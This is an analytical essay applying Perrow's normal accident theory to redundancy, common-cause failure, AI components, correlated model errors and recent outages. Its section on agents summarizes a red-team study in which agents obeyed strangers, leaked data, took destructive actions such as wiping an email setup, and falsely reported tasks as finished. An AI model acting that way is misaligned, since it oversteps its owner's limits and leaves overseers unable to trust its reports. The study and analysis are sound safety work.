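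The time available also depends partly on design. Perrow notes that the steam generators in a Babcock & Wilcox plant can boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes for two designs from other manufacturers. Babcock & Wilcox argued that its design had advantages in other kinds of accident.

### Backups that fail together

Perrow uses his fourth premise to answer the objection that more protection could prevent these accidents. If every added device brings new ways to fail, more protection won't necessarily lower the accident rate. Redundancy is the main test of this claim.

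If two backups each fail once in every 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). If instead 10 percent of each backup's failures come from a shared cause that always disables both, that cause alone disables both once in 1,000 demands. Each backup also has a 0.9 percent chance of failing from a separate cause, so both fail by coincidence about 0.008 percent of the time. The total is 0.108 percent, or about once in 925 demands, nearly eleven times the rate for independent backups.

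If each of *n* backups fails with probability *q* and a fraction *β* of those failures has a shared cause, the probability that all of them fail is about *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ. Adding backups shrinks only the second term. The table shows how often all the backups fail when *q* is 1 in 100.

| Backups | No shared causes | 1 percent shared | 10 percent shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
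| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |

If 10 percent of failures have a shared cause, a third backup adds almost no protection, and no number of further backups will bring the chance of total failure below 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared fraction to 1 percent helps far more, even with only two backups. The same limit applies to AI models that check one another's work, if they tend to make the same mistakes. An analyst who assumes that failures are independent may badly underestimate the risk without noticing, because shared causes are rare enough that a few years of normal operation might not reveal them.

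A flight from Miami to Nassau in May 1983 was a nearly fatal example of this. The aircraft, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, carried 172 people. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a warning light for low oil pressure came on for one engine at 9:15 a.m., and the crew shut that engine down and turned back. The lights for the other two engines then came on, and both engines had stopped by 9:33. The NTSB's full report describes how the aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000, where the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. They landed using that engine at 9:46, and nobody was hurt.

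Mechanics had left the O-ring seals off the magnetic plug in each of the three engines' oil systems, so the oil leaked out. Staff regularly removed these plugs to look for metal particles, an early sign of engine trouble. This check, which was meant to prevent engine failure, had introduced the same fault into all three engines. *The Eastern Airlines L1011 Common Mode Engine Failure* classes the case as a common-mode failure (also called a common-cause failure) that came from maintenance.

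But this case doesn't show that such failures are unavoidable. The NTSB found that the airline had had 12 earlier incidents of oil loss on this type of engine in less than two years. In three of them, the crew had to shut down one engine because its plug had no seals. The investigators blamed the mechanics, but also supervisors who didn't insist on the proper procedure and managers who misjudged the earlier incidents. If the mechanics had serviced the engines on different nights, the same mistake would probably have disabled only one engine at a time.

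The near meltdown of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966 is better evidence for the premise. Dulac and colleagues recount that a piece of zirconium, which the designers had put inside the reactor as an extra safety feature, broke off and stopped coolant from reaching the core, part of which melted. This accident could not have happened without the zirconium. The piece was not a spare, however, so the case concerns safety devices in general more than redundancy.

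Three Mile Island provides a similar example. The unit's relief valve had stuck once before, when control room staff had no easy way to tell whether it was open. The misleading light was added to fix this, but it could be wrong in exactly the situation it was for. One Babcock & Wilcox official hesitated even over an instrument to show the water level in the core, a seemingly obvious improvement, because he thought it would add to other problems.

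Safety devices can also act when they shouldn't. Perrow's book describes how a short circuit in a safety device ran down the power supplies of a Ranger, an American moon probe, before it reached the moon. An engineer concluded that more redundancy means more chances for a device to act wrongly. If either of two devices can shut a process down, and each does so wrongly once in 100 days, the process will stop needlessly about twice as often as with one. Perrow also quotes E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who thought that added complexity itself led to common-cause failures and complained that every proposed fix added still more components.

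People add further problems. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, took up the case of guards at nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards and patrols at these sites. Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons:

- **Common-cause failure.** An extra guard may be the one who helps the thieves. Suppose that each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such a person. A force of 10 then has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has almost a 10 percent chance.
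- **Shirking.** Guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully themselves.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks, as officials did when they trusted *Challenger*'s second O-ring.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simplified security system as its managers added guards. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-cause failure. The simulation shows that the effect can arise under plausible assumptions, but it does not measure how large the effect is at any real site. By contrast, high reliability researchers list redundancy among the features of safe organizations, according to *High reliability organizations* (2019).

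The evidence supports a limited version of Perrow's premise. Redundancy stops helping once most failures come from causes that the redundant parts share, and an extra device sometimes causes the accident. But the two emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, which were also added protection, would probably have saved the core if the crew had left them running. These cases don't show that added devices usually do more harm than good, so each device needs its own assessment.

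### Central command and local discretion

*Accidents, Normal* describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. In a tightly coupled system, the process moves too fast for discussion, and only people at the top can see the whole system, so they need to make the decisions. In a complex system, small failures combine in odd ways that only people close to the equipment can make sense of, so they need freedom to act. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both arrangements at once, which Perrow thinks is difficult and "perhaps impossible". He found that most risky systems were too centralized, and he saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make them less efficient.

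The history of the emergency cooling pumps supports him. The crew at Three Mile Island could not have made its most serious mistake if it had been unable to override the pumps. After the accident, experts issued new instructions that favoured leaving the pumps on. Within months, Perrow reports, these instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts revised them to be closer to the old ones. Fixed rules failed both times because the right action depended on the kind of leak, which neither the people who wrote the rules nor the operators could always identify.

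Local staff don't necessarily understand an odd situation better than anyone else. At Three Mile Island, the people closest to the equipment misread it for over two hours. Leveson and colleagues argue that front-line workers can improvise safely only if they have information about the whole system, or if the system's parts are separate enough that a local decision doesn't affect the rest. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. This works because the sailor can only call the landing off, which is almost always safe, and because there is little other traffic around.

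Leveson and colleagues mention near misses in which a pilot broke off a landing at a busy airport and came too close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A smarter pilot or a stricter chain of command would not have removed that danger. Leveson and colleagues suggest different procedures, new runways or less traffic. High reliability researchers instead argue that good organizations shift authority up and down the chain of command as the situation requires.

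The dilemma arises wherever no default action is safe and nobody understands the whole situation. It need not cause an accident, because organizations can divide decisions by type instead of choosing one arrangement for everything. For example, a company can let anyone stop a process but allow only a few people to restart it. This is harder with nuclear reactors, which keep producing heat after they are shut down.

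### Remedies other than redundancy

Dulac and colleagues accept much of what Perrow says about redundancy, but their main objection is that he considers no other engineering remedy. His pessimism would be justified if every safety measure were a spare part or an extra alarm, because making a complex system safer would then always make it more complex. But they rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety. They prefer to remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, or to remove unnecessary complexity. Designers can also loosen the coupling between parts, or fit interlocks that prevent an unsafe combination of actions. A measure can be as simple as giving two plugs different shapes so that a technician can't connect the wrong ones. Analysts using STPA, Leveson's own method of hazard analysis,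 look for unsafe control actions whether or not any part has failed.

These measures don't require anyone to know every interaction in advance. If a plant no longer stores a poisonous gas, no combination of failures can release it. Some of the measures also avoid adding new components whose failures would need study, although a substitute material may have hazards of its own.

The objection is unfair to Perrow. He recommends redesigning risky systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and he thinks that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. He gives air traffic control as an example and allows that nuclear plants may follow in time. Dulac and colleagues grant that Perrow's two dimensions offer a clue to designing safer systems.

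The objection does succeed, though, against the inevitability argument. Perrow says in his book that accidents are inevitable "given the system characteristics", and designers can change those characteristics. His premises may show that a particular design will keep having system accidents, but not that every way of generating nuclear power or running a chemical plant will. To show that, he would also have to establish, for each technology separately, that no safer design could do the job at an acceptable cost.

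The two sides are closest on the trade-off between safety and efficiency. Leveson and colleagues concede that linear, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not achieve a system's goals in an acceptable way. Engineers can inform the decision about how much efficiency to give up for safety, but they cannot settle it. Dulac and colleagues call this a "trans-scientific" question, borrowing the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term. Perrow is more doubtful that owners will choose the safer design, because competition pushes them to run plants hotter, faster and bigger.

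Babcock & Wilcox originally designed its reactors to keep running when the turbine shut down. This design relied heavily on the relief valve, and at least 11 such valves had failed at other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. After the accident, following discussions with the NRC, the company arranged for the reactor to shut down whenever the turbine did. The change made the plants less dependent on the valve without adding a backup. It was delayed because the original design avoided expensive downtime.

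## What AI components change

Adding an AI component can move a system on Perrow's chart, just as wider spacing between aircraft moved air traffic control. The direction depends on the component's properties and on what people connect it to. Scholars who applied the theory to AI up to 2023 mostly expected accidents to become more likely, but agents that run programs and send messages were uncommon then.

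### Earlier applications of the theory

Maas wrote about regulating "normal AI accidents" in a 2018 conference paper, and Chan took up the subject at a workshop on responsible AI in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) builds on both, citing Maas for the danger that companies racing to deploy AI will neglect testing, and Chan for the harm a model can do when real cases differ from its training data.

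*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turned the theory into a procedure for rating an AI system before it fails. The analyst picks something the AI's output can affect, such as a valve, and rates how tightly the AI is coupled to it and how complex their interactions are. Complex interactions get the worst rating, "catastrophic", if the coupling is tight, but only "medium" if it is loose. Four more ratings show whether people could step in: the delay before an output takes effect, how much of the system's state the operators can observe, how often they look, and how easily they can correct a failure. If a failure would be hard to correct and the system can't stop, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that doesn't use AI.

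One of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. They estimated that a malicious person controlling its movements could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. They later added a footnote because a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. The ratings also depend on judgement, a complaint Hopkins made about Perrow's own concepts. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the difference between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective".

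Bianchi and colleagues judged the AI of their day to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change as developers combined models, for example by putting a language model (a system that generates text) in a self-driving car. They also proposed two additions to Perrow's dimensions:

- **Availability.** Few organizations can build a reactor, but anyone can download a model and run it.
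- **Incompleteness.** AI systems usually work only up to a certain level of accuracy, and less well in new settings.

Neither availability nor incompleteness is quite a third axis for the chart. Availability increases the number of systems in use, so even a low accident rate produces more accidents in total. Incompleteness makes the first small failure more frequent, but Perrow already assumes that parts fail. Some of the incidents Bianchi and colleagues list are also poor examples of the theory. In one, a translation system rendered "Good morning" as "Attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. A single part failed, and people acted on its output as usual.

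Later papers have used Perrow's work for other purposes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates risks that develop along a linear path from those that arise through feedback and interaction, and recommends methods such as STPA for the second group. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) focuses more on how organizations come to see a practice that breaks safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that many approaches to AI confuse safety with better performance, which is a sound objection because a more accurate model can still be part of a harmful interaction.

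### How each property moves a system

The table shows the main direction in which six common properties of AI components move a system.

| Property | Interactive complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that people can't read from the design | Higher | Little direct effect |
| Worse performance in unfamiliar conditions | Higher | Little direct effect |
| Speed | Little direct effect | Tighter |
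| Operators who lose practice | Higher | Tighter |
| Agents that find their own routes between parts | Higher | Tighter or looser |
| Many services resting on a few models | Higher | Tighter |

An engineer can, in principle, read a conventional controller's program and work out how it will respond to any input. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, so developers have to learn its behaviour by testing it. Bianchi and colleagues therefore call the complexity of such models "unknown", citing the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. But a component's size is a poor guide to interactive complexity. A huge model that only suggests labels for holiday photographs interacts with almost nothing. Opacity matters more when a model's output goes to several other parts, because operators then can't predict what those parts will receive.

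Poor performance in unfamiliar conditions can act as a latent defect. Williams and Yampolskiy note that some image classifiers that do well on ordinary tests fail when someone changes a single pixel. In a plant, another failure may create the unfamiliar conditions. If a pump stops or a sensor sticks, the AI component receives readings unlike those it learned from, and may go wrong just when the first fault needs attention.

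Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older example of this kind of surprise. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run, could work well for a long time and then suddenly begin to oscillate. During quiet periods the incoming signal carried too little information to keep the settings correct, so they drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller became stable again. To an operator who didn't know this, the fault would have seemed to start and stop for no reason. Designers had no way to predict it because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant.

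Speed tightens coupling if an output takes effect before anyone can check it. On an assembly line, a worker usually has a few seconds to notice a problem and stop the next step. Automated share trading can fail catastrophically before its operators know that anything is wrong. A model that writes a report in two seconds doesn't tighten coupling if nobody acts on the report until a person reads it the next morning. Speed also increases the number of mistakes. A clerk who handles 50 claims a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong makes one mistake a day, whereas a model with the same error rate that handles 50,000 makes 1,000.

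Operators' loss of practice affects both coupling and complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that as automation increases, operators pay less attention, understand the system less and become worse at taking over. For example, a driver who rarely drives may suddenly have to take control when the car's software fails. Skilled people are a form of slack, so losing them tightens coupling. Interactions also become harder to follow, since a process that baffles a beginner can look linear to someone with years of experience. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a general effect of automation and don't measure how strong it is with AI.

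### Agents that connect parts by themselves

Bianchi and colleagues called AI loosely coupled because few people were connecting models together, but that is much less true now. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a free framework that gives a language model a lasting memory, messaging accounts, a schedule and tools for running programs. By default, an agent built on it starts up every 30 minutes, goes through a checklist and can act on what it finds. Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. When one agent acts on another's post, one model's output becomes another's input, although no developer designed that particular link.

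An AI agent with access to email, files and a command line can connect any of these to any other. A diagram of the system will show the accounts and tools, but not the order in which the agent will combine them. These combinations raise the system's interactive complexity, but counting the connections in its design will probably miss the increase.

The effect on coupling is less clear. The effects of a wrong action can spread quickly if the agent doesn't wait for approval. But Perrow treats improvised substitutes as a sign of loose coupling, and agents can provide them. If the usual supplier's website is down, an agent may find another supplier and keep a storeroom full. The same ability can lead it to a harmful workaround, and its owner may not be able to tell in advance whether it will improvise a useful substitute or a harmful one.

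Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of system in a live setting. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, storage and the ability to run commands on isolated virtual machines. The agents ran on the language models Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5 and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

The results include eleven case studies of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, took destructive actions and used computing resources without limit. Some accepted false identities, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

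The first case study is closest to what Perrow had in mind. A researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a secret, then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account. After the researcher had agreed more than once, it wiped its local email setup. Its owner could no longer use it for email, but the message was still on the email provider's server. The agent nevertheless reported that the secret was gone. Its report reflected the command and not the result, much like the valve light at Three Mile Island.

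The harm was small, and the owner repaired it by reinstalling the email software. A person also kept pushing for deletion, so the interaction between parts was hardly spontaneous. But the case shows how a missing tool, a request for secrecy and broad permissions can combine to produce an outcome that is hard to foresee from any one of them alone.

India's chief economic adviser, writing in the business newspaper Mint, goes much further and places networks of agents in Perrow's dangerous category. He argues that nobody predicted the failures, and that companies should not deploy agents broadly if further testing finds the range of possible failures too large and the potential harm too severe. He makes a good point about coupling, since a corrupted memory file can affect every later session. But in several of the case studies, the researchers were testing for a failure they already had in mind.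 They wanted to see whether agents would disclose sensitive data or obey strangers, and whether someone could trap them in endless loops, and the details surprised people more than the types of failure did.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how common it was. They report five further cases in which the agents did not fail, such as by refusing to help forge an email. Humans started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even when told to work alone. So in practice these agents were less tightly coupled than their design allowed. More reliable scheduling would make the coupling tighter.

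### Many services and a few models

A model that many services use is a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense. If a clinic, a bank and a delivery company all rely on one model, an outage or a faulty update can affect all three at once. Coupling also becomes tighter if none of them can switch quickly to another model. Buying models from different companies can help with outages, but it helps less with errors, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

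*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In a dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13 percent of the time. In a second dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

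Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent (0.75 to the power of 20) would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference.

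Random choice is too weak a baseline because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline with 38 models and ten sets of test questions. They calculated how often each pair of models should fail together, given how often each model was wrong and how often the other models chose a question's wrong answers. On average, pairs still failed together more often than this baseline predicted. The excess was modest, at roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no excess and 1 means the greatest possible excess.

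Tieman and Markou then looked for signs of which models would fail together. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. The more patterns the answers share, the more space this saves. They corrected for patterns due only to which characters each model used. The excess was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. On their own, differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing. These are associations across a fixed group of models, but they suggest that an operator should test how two models behave before relying on who made them.

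Voting among models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model may come from weaker models outvoting it, which could happen to some extent even without shared errors.

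N-version programming is a long-standing form of this idea, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on each result. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI makes extra versions easier to produce, so researchers have asked whether AI-written versions fail independently.

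*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of people. It combined different agent systems, models and programming languages to attempt 69 programs, 48 of which passed an initial test. Out of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometrical fault, calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

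Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the technique is useful. Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting did less against the shared faults, and 32 percent of the groups of three still failed at least once, compared with 44 percent of single programs.

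In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. They compared how many failures the programs shared with how many they would share if failures were independent. For example, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests independently should share one failure on average. The tested programs shared far more than independence would predict. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

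### When one model checks another

Shared errors matter most when a second model is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In a plant, such a checker would pass the errors that both models shared.

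A model is a particularly poor judge of its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. Models were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis accounted for some models being more lenient overall and some errors being easier to accept.

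Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents, then compared ten ways of reviewing them over 900 sessions. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model in a fresh session and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from that model's ability than from combining models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The result needs repeating, because Song discarded one set of sessions whose origin was uncertain, and the raw output of the remaining same-model reviews no longer exists.

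Organizations can also overestimate how independent their checks are. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the usual engineering standard for independent review requires the reviewer to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet this standard while using the same model, and so share its blind spots. The paper proposes measuring how often the particular pair fails together. This seems right, since the value of a second model, like that of a second pump, depends on what it shares with the first.

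### The case that AI makes accidents less likely

Perrow's argument relies heavily on operators being unable to work out what is happening in time, and AI may help most with this. At Three Mile Island, the signs of an open valve were scattered among the alarms. A model that compared every reading at once could have put the important alarms first and shown that a stuck valve would explain them. Conventional software could have done some of this, but only for combinations of readings that someone had programmed in advance.

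AI could also help organizations act on warnings before an accident. A language model could have read every safety report that utilities sent to the NRC and compared each one with the design of every plant. It might have connected the valve failure at Davis-Besse with Michelson's analysis and the reactors at Three Mile Island. People would still have to act on its findings, but they would have far fewer reports to consider.

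Speed can also be an advantage. A machine may be able to intervene when trouble spreads too fast for a person to respond. If it recognizes the trouble correctly, it restores some of the slack that the fast process removed. Correct recognition is difficult because the dangerous cases are often unfamiliar.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe two early tools that help people diagnose failures. One predicts how an image-captioning system will fail, including when small errors in several parts add up. The other lets a simulated household robot explain in plain language why it failed. The robot's explanations were right about 90 percent of the time and helped inexperienced users correct the problem, especially when they gave a reason as well as naming the failed action.

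A misleading explanation can be worse than a simple notice that something is broken. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges that disagreed added to the confusion. If one explanation in ten is wrong and operators can't tell which, they may waste time on the wrong repair. *The Missing Variable* (2025) treats an AI system that advises operators as one more part of a complex system of people and machines, and recommends displays that don't overload operators. An AI adviser therefore has to improve operators' understanding more than it complicates the control room.

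AI can sometimes replace a complicated set of older components. Machine translation used to pass a sentence through several separate steps, such as identifying parts of speech and looking up words. Now a single network does the whole job, so there are fewer connections through which an error can spread from one component to another. Bianchi and colleagues regret the change because checks between the old steps could stop an error. Whether the single network is safer depends on whether those checks caught more errors than the extra steps introduced.

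Finally, many uses of AI are still loosely coupled. A person who asks a model to draft a letter can read it before sending it, and someone whose email filter hides a useful message can find it if searches include the junk folder. Williams and Yampolskiy gave a robot vacuum cleaner the highest score for how easily a failure could be corrected, since its owner can reset it or clean the floor by hand. Designers can preserve this slack even in riskier settings. For a language model connected to a car's brakes and steering, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen where the user confirms each action.

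This is a strong case for careful use, and it shows that AI need not push a system towards the combination of complex interactions and tight coupling that Perrow considered dangerous. But the evidence for the diagnostic tools comes from image captions and a simulated robot, and the benefits at Three Mile Island are judged in hindsight. The protection people provide also depends on their staying attentive. A confirmation screen gives the user time to stop a mistake, but it won't help much once they have learned to press "yes" without reading.

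## Recent failures tested against the definition

Six failures between November 2025 and November 2026 left enough of a record to test Perrow's definition of a system accident as an unanticipated interaction of several failures. Two of them, an outage at Microsoft and a halt to air traffic in the United States, happened a day apart, and investigators have found no AI among their causes. The other four had AI somewhere inside, from a data file for a machine-learning model to a large group of agents that broke into another company's systems. The same questions apply to each:

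1. Did parts interact in a way that nobody had planned?
2. Was there time to intervene?
3. Did any part fail?
4. What role did AI play?
5. Was the general type of failure already known?

Whether an accident counts as unforeseen depends on how much detail the description includes. Almost every accident is foreseen in general terms, since everyone knows that overloaded machines fail, but nobody predicts which server will stop at which minute. It is more useful to ask, as with retry storms, whether the people responsible knew that their own system could behave in this way. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own failures, and they have some interest in calling a failure a freak event or somebody else's mistake.

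### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a package of office services that includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for chat and meetings. Connections to Exchange Online pass through gateway servers, which forward each request to the right machine. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems with different designs, so that a service can move to one when the other has trouble.

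Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a latent defect in the version of Windows that ran on these gateways. Microsoft's report and the press accounts of its findings give this sequence:

1. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers, and the fix contained the defect. It reached the whole fleet over several weeks and ran for more than three months without visible harm.
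2. Load tests had missed the defect. As El Cronista (2026) reports, the tests used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores.
3. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Microsoft treats such a move, called a failover, as routine.
4. About 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service at the time.
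5. From 16:20 UTC, with North American traffic at its peak, servers ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding.
6. Traffic systems sent the failed servers' requests to healthy servers, which then failed as well. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.
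7. Partitions in the network should have kept the trouble inside one group of servers. A separate fault stopped them from working, and the outage became global.

The defect involved lock contention, in which tasks have to wait for a lock that only one of them can hold at a time. A machine with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them compete for the lock. The newest and most powerful servers were therefore the most likely to seize up, but the test laboratory used smaller machines, where the problem was least likely to appear.

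Published accounts disagree on two details, neither of which changes how the failure spread. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who explained the outage on 16 November, blamed the missing 14 percent on an unrelated problem the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. El Cronista gives the 80 percent as a share of the North American servers, while Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) gives it as a share of all the affected gateway servers.

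The spread resembles the pool of ten servers sharing one load. If the gateway servers share traffic equally and 14 percent are missing, each remaining server carries about 16 percent more than usual, which Microsoft's spare capacity could absorb. With 80 percent missing, each would face five times its usual share. Overload also made recovery hard, because built-up traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back and made them unresponsive again.

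Microsoft took until 19:20 UTC, three hours after users lost their email, to establish that the cause was the number of missing servers and not a surge in traffic. Its usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a patch, restart it again and return it to the pool. The first such repair on part of the fleet came at 07:20 the next morning, and email was down for almost 24 hours in total.

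About 15 hours passed between the Teams failover and the collapse, but nothing looked wrong during that time, so there seemed to be no reason to intervene. The failover was routine, the reduced capacity was enough for the traffic, and nobody knew about the defect. Once servers began to fail, the rerouting was automatic and faster than the diagnosis.

The defect alone does not explain the outage. It had been present for more than three months without causing disruption, and the outage could not have gone global unless the partitions had also failed. Microsoft is probably right that the other conditions would have caused no disruption without the defect, so one could still call this a component failure. But Microsoft also describes the maintenance, the failover and the peak traffic as normal operation, even in combination, so its engineers had evidently not expected them to be dangerous together.

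A better reason for doubt is that the type of failure was well known. Huang and colleagues had counted four metastable failures at Microsoft's cloud service Azure by 2022, and engineers build partitions between groups of servers because they expect that failures may spread. But Microsoft had not anticipated that a fix would turn its strongest servers into its weakest, or that the partitions would fail on the same day. That is enough to make the outage a system accident, though one of a familiar kind.

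The outage also supports Perrow's premise that safety measures create new interactions. A fix introduced the defect, the failover was meant to keep Teams running, and rerouting normally keeps users from noticing a broken server. The failover may still have helped, since Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage.

Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes its early statement that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista reports that the final findings also excluded the use of AI tools. But AI services failed along with the email. OpenAI recorded errors in its Microsoft 365 connector, which gives its models access to a user's files and messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said its connector's mail, calendar and search tools returned errors for many requests. Some features of Copilot, Microsoft's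 AI assistant, also stopped working.

AI agents can also depend on ordinary infrastructure. A company whose agent sorts its orders from incoming email would have lost the agent's help that day, even if the language model was running perfectly. IBTimes Australia also reports cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in the British health service, and cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

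Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) calls the event "a perfect storm" and says similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes its planned repairs, which include smaller failure zones. Perrow would probably agree that the repairs would prevent outages caused by the same sequence of failures, but doubt that they would prevent other similar outages.

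### The air traffic ground stop, 13 November 2026

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours because of work on one telecommunications line in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA was replacing old copper lines with fibre-optic cable. Its contractor, L3Harris, was installing Juniper Networks routers to translate between the old signals and modern internet traffic. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* explains that the routers carry radio signals between controllers and the antennas that reach aircraft.

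FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the latest findings on 1 December. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), an L3Harris technician first tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, then had trouble again when he returned on 13 November. He didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault, which made the connection unstable and kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals over the backup line, which was still copper.

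Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* adds that a setting called multicasting, which sends one message to many recipients, was on by default although the site did not need it. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, a low rate that still destabilized the older equipment. Strangely, a router in Amarillo, Texas, which L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier, started flooding the network too. Blocking both sites stabilized the network.

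MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 and allowed them again at 8:15. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and every aircraft in the air landed safely.

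Whether there was time to intervene therefore depends on the system considered. The communications network was tightly coupled, and a fault at one minor site reached most of the country before anyone traced it. Air traffic as a whole had more slack because controllers could keep aircraft on the ground, which is nearly always safe, and use the remaining channels to land those already flying. This supports Perrow's later view that air traffic control has become more loosely coupled, even though the computer network underneath it has not.

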